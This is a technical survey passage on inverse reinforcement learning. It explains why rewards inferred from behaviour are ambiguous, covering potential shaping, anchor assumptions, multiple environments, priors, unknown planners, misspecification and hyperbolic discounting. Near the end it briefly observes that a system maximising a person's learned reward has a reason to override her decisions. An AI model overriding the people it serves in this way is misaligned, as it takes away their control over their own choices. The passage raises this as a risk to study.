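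Skalse and Abate prove that potential shaping and S′-redistribution, alone or combined, never alter a Boltzmann-rational person's policy, and that any other change to her rewards does. The same is true of maximum-entropy behaviour, another popular model. Here the person maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\right],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable her choice in a state is and $\alpha$ is the weight she gives to it. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of limited rationality, with the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. If she might miss a connection, she may sensibly prefer the direct train, even though a perfect planner would take the faster route.

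Economists use an equivalent model in which a person always does what she likes best at the time, but what she likes best depends partly on random influences that the observer cannot see. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable scales, the two models give every action the same probability. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show whether someone chooses unpredictably for its own sake or has passing whims.

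For people who always act optimally, the ambiguity is larger. A reward function $R_2$ leads to the same optimal actions as $R_1$ if and only if there is a number $\psi(s)$ for each state such that

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')] \leq \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. The numbers $\psi(s)$ are the new values of the states. An optimal action must achieve this value, and every other action must fall short of it, but it does not matter by how much. If $\psi$ is zero in both states of the two-state environment, the penalties of 0.9 and 1.9 can become any two positive numbers. Observing mistakes therefore helps. A Boltzmann-rational person reveals how much worse the second-best action is by how often she takes it, while someone who never makes mistakes reveals only that it is worse.

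This result assumes that a person with several optimal actions in a state sometimes takes each of them. The zero function then fits only if she takes every action in every state. If she might always pick the same one of several equally good actions, the zero function fits whatever she does. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer then cannot even be sure of recovering the right optimal policies.

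In practice an observer sees how a person acts only in the states she reaches. A Boltzmann-rational person eventually tries every action, so only the rewards in unreachable states remain unknown. But someone who always acts optimally and starts in state 2 of the two-state environment will never leave that state. An observer can infer from her behaviour that state 1 is not worth visiting, but not what she would do there.

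### When the ambiguity does no harm

Potential shaping and S′-redistribution do no harm if an AI system uses the learned reward function in the same environment it was learned in, with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by these two changes and multiplication by a positive number. A system that correctly models a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy person will therefore learn a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, including the suboptimal ones.

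Optimal behaviour guarantees only the first of these, except in an environment with a single state and two actions. In the two-state environment, if the system has learned penalties of 10 for staying in state 1 and 0.1 for leaving state 2, it has the right optimal policy. But it ranks "always stay" and "always move" in the wrong order when a coin toss decides where the person starts. Under the true reward, always staying is worth 5 on average and always moving is worth 0. Under the learned penalties, always staying is worth −50 and always moving about −0.5. As Skalse and colleagues point out, many learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it can matter how a reward function ranks policies that are not optimal.

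### Changes in the environment

An AI system can reproduce what a person does in a familiar environment by copying her policy, without using a reward function. Reward functions are most useful for predicting what she would do, or what would be good for her, when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has hardly varied, so past purchases don't directly show what people would buy if it were lower. Economists inferred people's preferences from their behaviour under the high tax and used those preferences to predict what would happen under other rates.

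Reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one set of circumstances may produce different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose the chance of getting a job in the city falls from 3/4 to 1/2, with a discount factor of 0.8 as before. For the person who does not mind rejection, applying every year is now worth about 6.7 and staying in town is still worth 5, so she keeps applying. The man who gains 2 from a success and loses 6 from a failure now has an average reward of −2 for each application, which makes applying every year worth only about 3.3 to him, so he stops. An observer who had only seen them both apply when the chance was 3/4 could not have predicted that they would now act differently.

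Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem arises for any action whose transition probabilities differ in the new environment. S′-redistribution can give such an action any average reward there without changing its average reward in the old environment. The rewards for the possible next states have to satisfy only two equations, one for each environment, and these always have a solution when the probabilities differ. If many actions have new effects, we can therefore infer almost nothing from the old behaviour about what the person would want. The result applies to every behavioural model in which a person's choices depend on her rewards only through the values of her actions.

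Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They show that if the transition probabilities change for a single action in a single state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This is true whatever behaviour was observed and however small the change is.

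A tiny change in the chance of success can have a large effect because the rewards can be very large. Someone who gains 200 from a successful application and loses 600 from a failure also averages 0 when the chance of success is 3/4. If that chance drops to 0.74, his average falls to −8 and he stops applying. If he instead loses 200 from a success and gains 600 from a failure, the same drop raises his average to 8 and he applies more eagerly than before.

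A different discount factor causes similar trouble, for instance when an AI system plans further ahead than the person it learned from. Suppose that the learned reward function contains potential shaping for a discount factor of 0.9, and the system plans with 0.8. The extra reward is

$$0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.8\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] + 0.1\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets is potential shaping for the new discount factor, so it has no effect on the optimal policy. The remainder is a bonus of $0.1\,\Phi(s')$ for arriving in state $s'$. If state 1 of the two-state environment has a potential of 100 and state 2 has a potential of 0, the system gains 10 points for every step that ends in state 1. It will go to state 1 and stay there, although the person only wanted to be in state 2. If the system planned with a discount factor of 0.89, a potential of 1,000 in state 1 would have the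 same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee is possible for any change in the discount factor, as long as a person's actions affect where she ends up.

These worst-case theorems show that a reward function learned from behaviour in one environment is not guaranteed to give good results in another. They do not show that a typical learned reward function will fail. An observer can dismiss some of the most damaging candidates as implausible, since few people mind a rejected application 600 times as much as they enjoy a year in town, but doing so requires knowledge about people that does not come from the recorded behaviour.

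The theorem about S′-redistribution also assumes that rewards can depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute. Some ambiguity remains even then, because the shaped rewards that failed in the two-state example depended only on the state and action. Many such functions fit the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person who likes being in state 2, one for each choice of potentials. After the two actions swap their effects in state 1, a function makes the correct action, "stay", optimal only if the potential of state 2 minus that of state 1 is less than 10/11. This difference is 0 for the true reward and 1 for the rule-follower's. To tell them apart, an observer needs further evidence, such as behaviour with a second discount factor or in a sufficiently different environment. Cao,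 Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied both for maximum-entropy behaviour.

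## What extra information narrows down the reward

An observer who knows a person's whole policy, and the rule by which she chooses, still has one unknown number for every state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula that shows where these numbers enter. If a person shows maximum-entropy behaviour with weight $\alpha$ on unpredictability, every reward function that fits her policy $\pi$ has the form

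$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except $V$, the values of the states. Every choice of $V$ gives a reward function that leads to exactly the observed policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain.

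The formula also holds for a Boltzmann-rational person if we replace its first term by minus the amount by which the action falls short of her best one. In the two-state environment, where she gets a reward of 1 for staying in state 2 and 0 for everything else, her choices show a shortfall of 0.9 for staying in state 1 and 1.9 for leaving state 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values $V_1$ and $V_2$, the candidates are

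$$\begin{aligned}
R(1,\text{stay}) &= 0.1\,V_1 - 0.9 & R(1,\text{move}) &= V_1 - 0.9\,V_2\\
R(2,\text{stay}) &= 0.1\,V_2 & R(2,\text{move}) &= V_2 - 0.9\,V_1 - 1.9
\end{aligned}$$

The true rewards correspond to $V_1 = 9$ and $V_2 = 10$. Setting both values to 0 gives the rewards of the rule-follower, who cares only about obeying her rule. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make a similar choice by treating $V$ as constant, which amounts to assuming that the person never thinks ahead.

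### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. They usually solve it by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. This adds $n$ assumptions, one for each free number.

Kang goes through the proof, which he credits to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. For the anchor action $a_s$, the formula rearranges to

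$$V(s) = R(s,a_s) - \alpha \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S') \mid s, a_s].$$

This looks like the equation for the return of someone who always takes the anchor action and gets a bonus at each step. The bonus is larger the less often the real person takes that action. The observer knows the anchor action's reward and the bonus, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for $V$. The first formula then gives all the other rewards.

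In the two-state environment, suppose the observer correctly assumes that moving has a reward of 0 in both states. Then $V_1 = 0.9\,V_2$ and $V_2 = 0.9\,V_1 + 1.9$, so $V_1 = 9$ and $V_2 = 10$. The observer can then correctly infer that staying has a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2.

Some anchors are easier to defend than others. In John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost is the price of a new engine. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 analysis of people reading serial fiction in paid episodes. It assumes that a reader who stops gets a reward of 0 from then on, which makes it possible to separate her enjoyment of the current episode from her hopes for later ones. But the anchor is wrong if what people do instead of reading is worth more to them at some points in the story than at others.

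A wrong anchor can lead to very wrong predictions. If the observer assumes that *staying* has a reward of 0 in both states, the equations give $V_1 = 9$ and $V_2 = 0$. Moving then seems to have a reward of 9 in state 1 and −10 in state 2. These rewards fit the person's behaviour perfectly. But if the two actions swap their effects in state 1 as before, so that "stay" leads to state 2, the observer will predict that she repeatedly chooses "move" to collect 9 each time, and that she would even leave state 2 to do so. She will usually choose "stay" instead, because it takes her to the state she likes.

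Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. Every policy is compatible with every anchor, so choosing an anchor doesn't limit which behaviour can be explained, but it also means that nobody can tell from the policy if the anchor is wrong.

### Watching the same person in different circumstances

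More evidence can replace an assumption. Cao and colleagues consider two people, who could also be one person at two times, with the same reward function but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Each policy gives an expression for the shared reward, and setting the two expressions equal gives linear equations for the two sets of values.

These equations fix the reward if the two environments are what Cao and colleagues call value-distinguishing. Write $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde P$ for the second discount factor and transition probabilities. The condition is that whenever two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

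$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. If any reward function then fits both policies, it is unique up to an added constant. There are $nk$ equations and only $2n$ unknowns, so the condition holds when the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The constant always remains. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which extends the analysis to three environments, also finds a degree of freedom that no observation of policies can remove.

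The swap in state 1 satisfies the condition. After the swap, a Boltzmann-rational person who likes being in state 2 chooses "stay" in state 1 with probability 0.71, while the rule-follower, who dislikes the action "stay" itself, chooses it with probability 0.29. A few dozen observations would be enough to tell them apart.

The equations rule out the other false candidates too. Nothing has changed in state 2, and the person behaves there as before, so both states must keep their old values. In state 1, "stay" is now her best action and leads to state 2, so the reward for "stay" must be $V_1 - 0.9\,V_2$. Before the swap it was $0.1\,V_1 - 0.9$. The two are equal only if $V_2 - V_1 = 1$, which rules out the rule-follower, whose values differ by 0. Every candidate that satisfies this condition is the true reward function plus a constant.

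Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two people. The rule-follower gains nothing by looking ahead, so she leaves state 1 with probability 0.71 whatever her discount factor. The person who likes state 2 benefits from moving only later, and she leaves with probability 0.62 when her discount factor is 0.5.

A deadline has a similar effect to a change in discount factor, which few people would make for a study. Cao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, behaviour over a fixed number of steps identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows what the person gets at the end. In the two-state environment, two steps are enough. With one step left, the person who likes staying in state 2 has no reason to go there and chooses at random in state 1, while the rule-follower still leaves with probability 0.71. But the observer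 needs many repetitions, because each run has only one last step.

All this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate object that Cao and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose the rule-follower minds *remaining in state 1* rather than the action "stay". After the swap she will choose "stay" with probability 0.71, just like the person who likes state 2, and the observer will mistake one for the other. Only the change in the discount factor or the deadline would reveal the difference.

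The person must also know that her circumstances have changed. Someone who likes state 2 but has not noticed the swap will keep choosing "move" with probability 0.71, so her behaviour will look the same as the original rule-follower's. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what their actions lead to match the actual probabilities. The observer most needs this assumption just after a change, but it is a strong one to make then.

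Environments that differ only slightly are of little use, even when every assumption of the theorem holds. Suppose the only change is that "stay" in state 1 now leads to state 2 one time in a hundred. In state 1, the person who likes state 2 will then choose to move 70.9 per cent of the time instead of 71.1, and the rule-follower's behaviour will not change. An observer would need hundreds of thousands of choices to see the difference. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policy can cause large errors in the reward when the equations are close to having more than one solution.

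Rawat and Rust call experiments that place people in different environments a luxury. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review models of how people choose routes and plan their days, and find little evidence from interventions or from transferring a model to another road network. A road closure can provide a second environment, but it also changes where other drivers go. An observer who ignores the resulting congestion may mistake its effects for drivers' preferences.

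### Restricting what the reward can depend on

Many researchers assume that the reward depends only on the state, so all actions in a state have the same reward. This assumption can be too strong to fit the evidence. In the two-state environment, equal rewards in state 1 require $V_2 - V_1 = 1$, while equal rewards in state 2 require $V_2 - V_1 \approx 2.1$. No reward that depends only on the state can satisfy both, because the person gets her reward for staying in state 2 and nothing on a step when she leaves. If she got 1 for every step that began in state 2, leaving would be worse than staying by 0.9 instead of 1.9. The two requirements would then agree and determine her reward up to a constant.

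The observer can sometimes find out that a reward doesn't depend only on the state, whereas an anchor can never be shown to be false. Even when the restriction to state-only rewards is true, it may leave some ambiguity. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if there is a state, possibly one of the two, from which one action can lead to the first and another action to the second. States connected by a chain of links also count as linked. If actions have deterministic effects, or if there are enough different actions, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked.

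For example, suppose a person can choose how to spend each day and each night, but days and nights always alternate. No day is then linked to any night. We could add 1 to the reward of every day and subtract $1/\gamma$ from the reward of every night without changing her behaviour. Her choices can show which days she likes best and which nights, but not whether she prefers days to nights, because she never chooses between a day and a night.

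Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known method, tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs. A system that had only learned to imitate successful walking failed completely, while one trained on the reward from the adversarial method developed a new way of crawling. According to Kang, the method's guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state, actions with certain effects, suitably connected states and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these is missing, the ambiguity can return. The ant test shows that the method can work in a favourable case, but Rawat and Rust think economic problems rarely meet the first two conditions. Prices and effort, for example, usually depend on a person's actions as well as her state.

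A less drastic restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features and estimate only the weights. If the only feature is "staying in state 2", the observer needs to find just one weight. The behaviour in each state gives a weight of 1, and this agreement is some evidence that the feature is right.

With more features, a wrong list may fit the behaviour as well as the right one. Suppose the observer uses the features "being in state 2" and "moving". The best weights, about 1.06 and −0.5, reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, even though she doesn't mind moving. After the swap in state 1, this model predicts that she will choose "stay" with probability 0.81, but the true probability is 0.71. This error is much smaller than the one from the wrong anchor because the model correctly represents her as wanting to be in state 2.

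### Prior distributions

Researchers who do not want to exclude any candidate can instead give each one a prior probability and update it on the person's behaviour. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced this Bayesian form of IRL in 2007. For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ and observed behaviour $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(R_1 \mid D)}{P(R_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

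If both functions lead to the same policy, any given behaviour is equally likely under each, so the first ratio on the right is always 1. An observer who starts out thinking that a liking for state 2 is nine times as probable as rule-following will still think so after a million observations in the original environment.

A method may rely on a prior even when none is stated. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell originally proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report that Ramachandran and Amir showed this amounts to choosing the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

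Such a prior happens to work well in the two-state environment. It gives the highest probability to the candidate whose rewards have the smallest total size. That total is 1 for the true function, 2.8 for the rule-follower's, and at least 1 for every other candidate. But if the person really were the rule-follower, the observer would see the same behaviour and, using this prior, would again infer a liking for state 2, this time wrongly.

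A prior can rest on good evidence about people in general, but it may mislead if this person is unusual. An observer can limit the damage by keeping the whole distribution over reward functions instead of only the most probable one, since the distribution still shows which questions her behaviour has left open.

### Decisions that do not need a unique reward function

Ambiguity does no harm when every remaining candidate reward function leads to the same decision. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and by Lars van der Laan and colleagues, which shows that some predictions about new circumstances are the same for every candidate.

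A simple case is a penalty of known size that leaves the effects of actions unchanged. Suppose the person loses 1.5 units of reward each time she stays in state 2. Under the true rewards, leaving is now better than staying by 0.5. Under the rewards from the wrong anchor, leaving is worth −10 and staying −10.5, so the difference is also 0.5. Potential shaping cancels out just as it did before the penalty, so the observer who got the swap badly wrong would predict the response to the penalty correctly.

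Using a charge to narrow down the reward requires knowing the charge in units of reward. For a road toll, the observer must know how drivers trade money against time, which is hard to learn if none of their current routes costs anything. Tran and colleagues warn that a reward function that reproduces current traffic may not predict the effects of a toll or a closure.

When the effects of actions do change, a rough assumption may still be enough. Suppose the observer doubts that moving has a reward of exactly 0, but is confident that it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in each state. The equations for moving give

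$$V_2 - V_1 = 1 + \frac{R(2,\text{move}) - R(1,\text{move})}{1.9},$$

so the difference in value is between 0.47 and 1.53. After the swap, "stay" is the best action in state 1 whenever this difference exceeds 1/11. All the remaining candidates therefore recommend it, and the observer does not need to choose between them.

Rawat and Rust also report a more general result from *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward learned by watching people in environments with linearly independent transition matrices can transfer to new environments even when it is not fully identifiable.

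The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of also does not need to identify the reward fully. Researchers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The trips probably do not determine every parameter, but the system can still recommend a route on existing roads if the reward functions that fit the trips all rank the same route best.

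Candidate reward functions that imply the same best action may still differ in how much that action matters. In the example with the rough assumption, starting in state 2 instead of state 1 could be worth between 0.47 and 1.53 units of reward to the person. If an assistant could move her from state 1 to state 2 immediately, but doing so reduced her reward by 1 unit, the move would be worthwhile under some candidates and not under others.

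## Inferring rewards when the person's way of choosing is unknown

Every method so far relies on knowing the rule by which a person turns her rewards into actions. Nobody knows this rule exactly, because people have systematic biases and also make random mistakes. An observer who doesn't assume a rule has to infer it together with the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine either.

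### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule a planner $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner represents all her rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ explains her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the policy she follows. They assume the observer knows $\pi$ completely, so more data would not help.

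Their first result is that any reward function can explain any policy $\pi$, because one can choose a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. In the two-state environment, suppose a person always moves from state 1 to state 2 and then stays there. An observer could claim that she hates state 2 and is very bad at getting what she wants, and her behaviour would not refute this.

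Watching the person in a second environment can narrow down her rewards when the planner is known, but it helps much less when the planner is unknown. Someone who maximises $R$ and someone who minimises $-R$ take the same actions in every environment, so an observer could not tell them apart by changing what the actions do.

Because the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, an AI system meant to help her risks a large loss whatever policy it follows. Loss here is how much worse a policy does than the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show this. For any policy, there is some reward function, possibly hers, under which the loss is at least half of the largest loss possible under any policy and any reward function.

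### Why simpler explanations do not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Three absurd explanations then turn out to be among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
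|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she likes least |
| Follows her policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

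To see why these are simple, write $K$ for the length of the shortest program. A program that describes a pair $(p,R)$ can also produce the policy, because it only needs an extra instruction to apply $p$ to $R$. In the other direction, a program that produces the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce any of the three pairs in the table. If $(p_0, R_0)$ is one of them, then

$$K(p_0, R_0) \;\leq\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\leq\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

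where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the additions. This is true for every pair that explains her behaviour, including the correct one.

The absurd explanation, that she follows her policy but wants nothing, can be almost as short as a sensible one, such as "she likes state 2 and plans well". A program can express it without listing everything she does, by working out her policy from the sensible explanation and then adding that she wants nothing.

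Every explanation $(p,R)$ also has an opposite that is about as simple. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward function the way $p$ treats its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, so the pair $(-p,-R)$ explains the same behaviour with the opposite desires, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function favours the explanation that she wants nothing, and limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the other two. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This excludes all three pairs, but it still allows a pair that combines one absurd explanation in some states with another in the rest.

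### What is proved and what is argued

The result that any reward function fits any policy needs no further assumptions. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can perform operations such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign. In a contrived language, the correct explanation could be a single character. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

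Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but they only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible explanation were 100 bits longer than an absurd one, the odds against it would be about $10^{30}$ to 1, and no observation of her behaviour could change them. If it were only a few bits longer, or slightly shorter, the prior would leave both with substantial probability.

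Their main argument for the conjecture is that human judgements about rationality are more complicated than they seem. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full explanation has to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices in the Allais paradox are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument.

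This shows that the sensible explanation contains a lot of information, but some of it may already be in the policy. A person's policy includes what she would say about her own mistakes, and a short rule, "believe what she says about her mistakes", could extract that information. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that how people assess themselves depends on details such as the order of the questions, so the rule would also have to specify which answers to believe.

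### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which desires are likely. One example might be that a hurried choice is more likely to be a mistake. They hope that a system given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

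The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that, in science, either of two theories will do if they always make the same predictions. An assistant needs more than predictions, because the hypotheses that a person is maximising a reward $R$ and that she is minimising a reward $-R$ predict the same behaviour, but what helps her under one harms her under the other.

Knowing how a person reaches her decisions may help us infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. Her cards suggest that she will probably win, but Bob's confidence suggests that she will lose. She decides to call. This makes sense if she wants money and is relying on her cards, or if she wants Bob to win and is relying on his confidence. Someone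 who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she relied on her cards or on Bob's confidence. But they would have to know what the parts of her reasoning represent, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

The same difficulty arises when a system influences the people it learns from. If someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, her purchase could mean that she has come to like the product or that the advertisement made her act against her own interests. Even if the system has the right reward function for her, it has a reason to override her decisions if it only tries to maximise her reward, since she does not always choose what is best for her.

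### A utility function that fits the record exactly

Similar trouble can arise even if the observer assumes the person is perfectly rational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' shopper, with her ten apples and two oranges, maximises a utility function that values only this exact sequence. This resembles the first explanation in the table because, under both, whatever the person does is what she wants. But the table's reward function still predicts what the person will do, because it covers every state. The shopper's utility function covers only one recorded sequence, so it can't predict her other choices.

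Requiring utility to be a sum of rewards for separate steps may not rule out this function. If each state's description includes everything she has bought so far, a reward of 1 for buying the second orange after exactly those purchases has the same effect. Representing promises requires such a description, but the more of the past it includes, the easier it is to fit a record without explaining it.

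Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that utility functions that are very hard to compute are less plausible as descriptions of people. This would count against a function that requires solving a difficult route-planning problem to compare two road networks, but not against the shopper's function, since checking a list of twelve purchases is easy.

### Models that are nearly right

Most researchers choose a behavioural model and hope that it is close enough to how the person actually chooses. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong the standard models can be before they lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

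The Boltzmann model is the most robust to errors about how the person chooses. An observer who assumes it will infer a reward function with the right optimal policies as long as the person tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Suppose that in the two-state environment she likes being in state 2 but takes the best action 70 per cent of the time in both states, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$ will conclude that the best action is better by 0.85 in each state. The true differences are 0.9 and 1.9, but the observer still identifies the best actions.

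Ranking the other policies correctly is harder. If a coin toss decides where she starts, this observer will think that always staying and always moving are equally good, although always staying is much better under her true rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that the only mistake that never affects the ranking is a wrong value of $\beta$, which just multiplies all the rewards by a positive number. For the maximum-entropy model, the only such mistake is a wrong weight on unpredictability. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, any misspecification can lead to errors, even if the observer only wants to find the best policies.

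These results treat any difference in the ranking as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead ask when the error stays below a chosen threshold $\varepsilon$. They again use the distance $d$ between reward functions, which runs from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking). Let $f$ be the Boltzmann or maximum-entropy model that the observer assumes, and $g$ the way the person really chooses. The error is guaranteed to be at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when there is a function $t$ such that

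$$g(R) = f(t(R)) \quad\text{and}\quad d(R, t(R)) \leq \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } R.$$

In other words, she must always act exactly as the model predicts for someone whose rewards are close to hers. She could satisfy this condition by acting as if applying for jobs were slightly less unpleasant than it is. But a bias that changes her behaviour only slightly can still violate the condition if the reward function that would explain her new behaviour is very different from her own.

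This happens with every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, including the two standard ones. Skalse and Abate prove that for any threshold below 1, there are arbitrarily small changes in behaviour that push the error above it. For example, suppose one person gains 0.01 each time she stays in state 2, and another loses 0.01. Their rewards are exact opposites, so the distance between them is 1. If both are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, the first stays in state 2 with probability 0.505 and the second with probability 0.498, and their behaviour in state 1 is even more similar. A small bias or error in estimating the probabilities could make an observer confuse them.

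In this example, both people choose almost at random, so the observer has reason not to draw strong conclusions. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers everyone, but an observer may still be able to draw reliable conclusions about someone who clearly favours some actions over others.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong probabilities

An observer may also be wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to. Skalse and Abate's 2024 results show that even small mistakes of this kind are not guaranteed to cause only small errors in the learned reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than a distance of 0.5 to her true reward, unless her actions have no effect on where she ends up. The same is true if any of the assumed transition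 probabilities is wrong. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so some error is almost certain.

Assuming the wrong discount factor can lead an observer to rule out a person's true reward. For the person in the small town, a year there is worth 1 and a year in the city is worth 2, but she stays put if her discount factor is 0.5. An observer who knows the rewards for staying and applying, but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.8, will conclude that a year in the city is worth at most 1.33 to her. With the correct discount factor, the observer will conclude that it is worth at most 2.33, which is consistent with the true value of 2.

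An observer who overestimates her chances makes the same mistake. If her discount factor is 0.8 but only one application in five succeeds, she will again stay in town. If the observer thinks that three in four succeed, he will conclude that the city is worth at most 1.33.

In both cases, the observer's knowledge of the other rewards limits the damage from small errors. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the upper limit is 2.09, which is still consistent with the truth. By contrast, the theorems allow any reward function, including ones with very large potentials or enormous rewards for rare outcomes. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward function is still a candidate.

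A wrong discount factor can also be harmless if a system uses it consistently. Suppose the system assumes Boltzmann rationality, learns a reward function with the wrong factor, and uses that factor to plan in the same environment. The learned rewards make the person's most frequent actions optimal, and these are also the best actions under her own rewards and discount factor. The mistake matters when the system plans with a different factor or in a different environment.

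### People whose plans change over time

A person with a constant discount factor never has a reason to abandon a plan just because time has passed. Psychological experiments suggest that people often abandon plans for this reason. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive constant $k$, fits this behaviour better.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has reward −1, exercising has reward −16, and enjoying the benefits one step later has reward 30. Going home has reward 0 and ends the episode. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = 1$ at the start, which is better than going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is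 worth $-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$, so going home is better.

What she does depends on how she deals with this change:

- A resolute person follows her original plan. She buys the membership and exercises.
- A naïve person does not foresee the change. She buys the membership and goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she would not exercise, so she goes home without buying the membership.

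An observer who assumes that the naïve person has a constant discount factor will badly misunderstand her. Someone who always acts optimally would buy a membership and go straight home only if buying it were worth at least as much as not buying it. If the observer knows that going home has reward 0, they will conclude that she does not mind paying for memberships she never uses.

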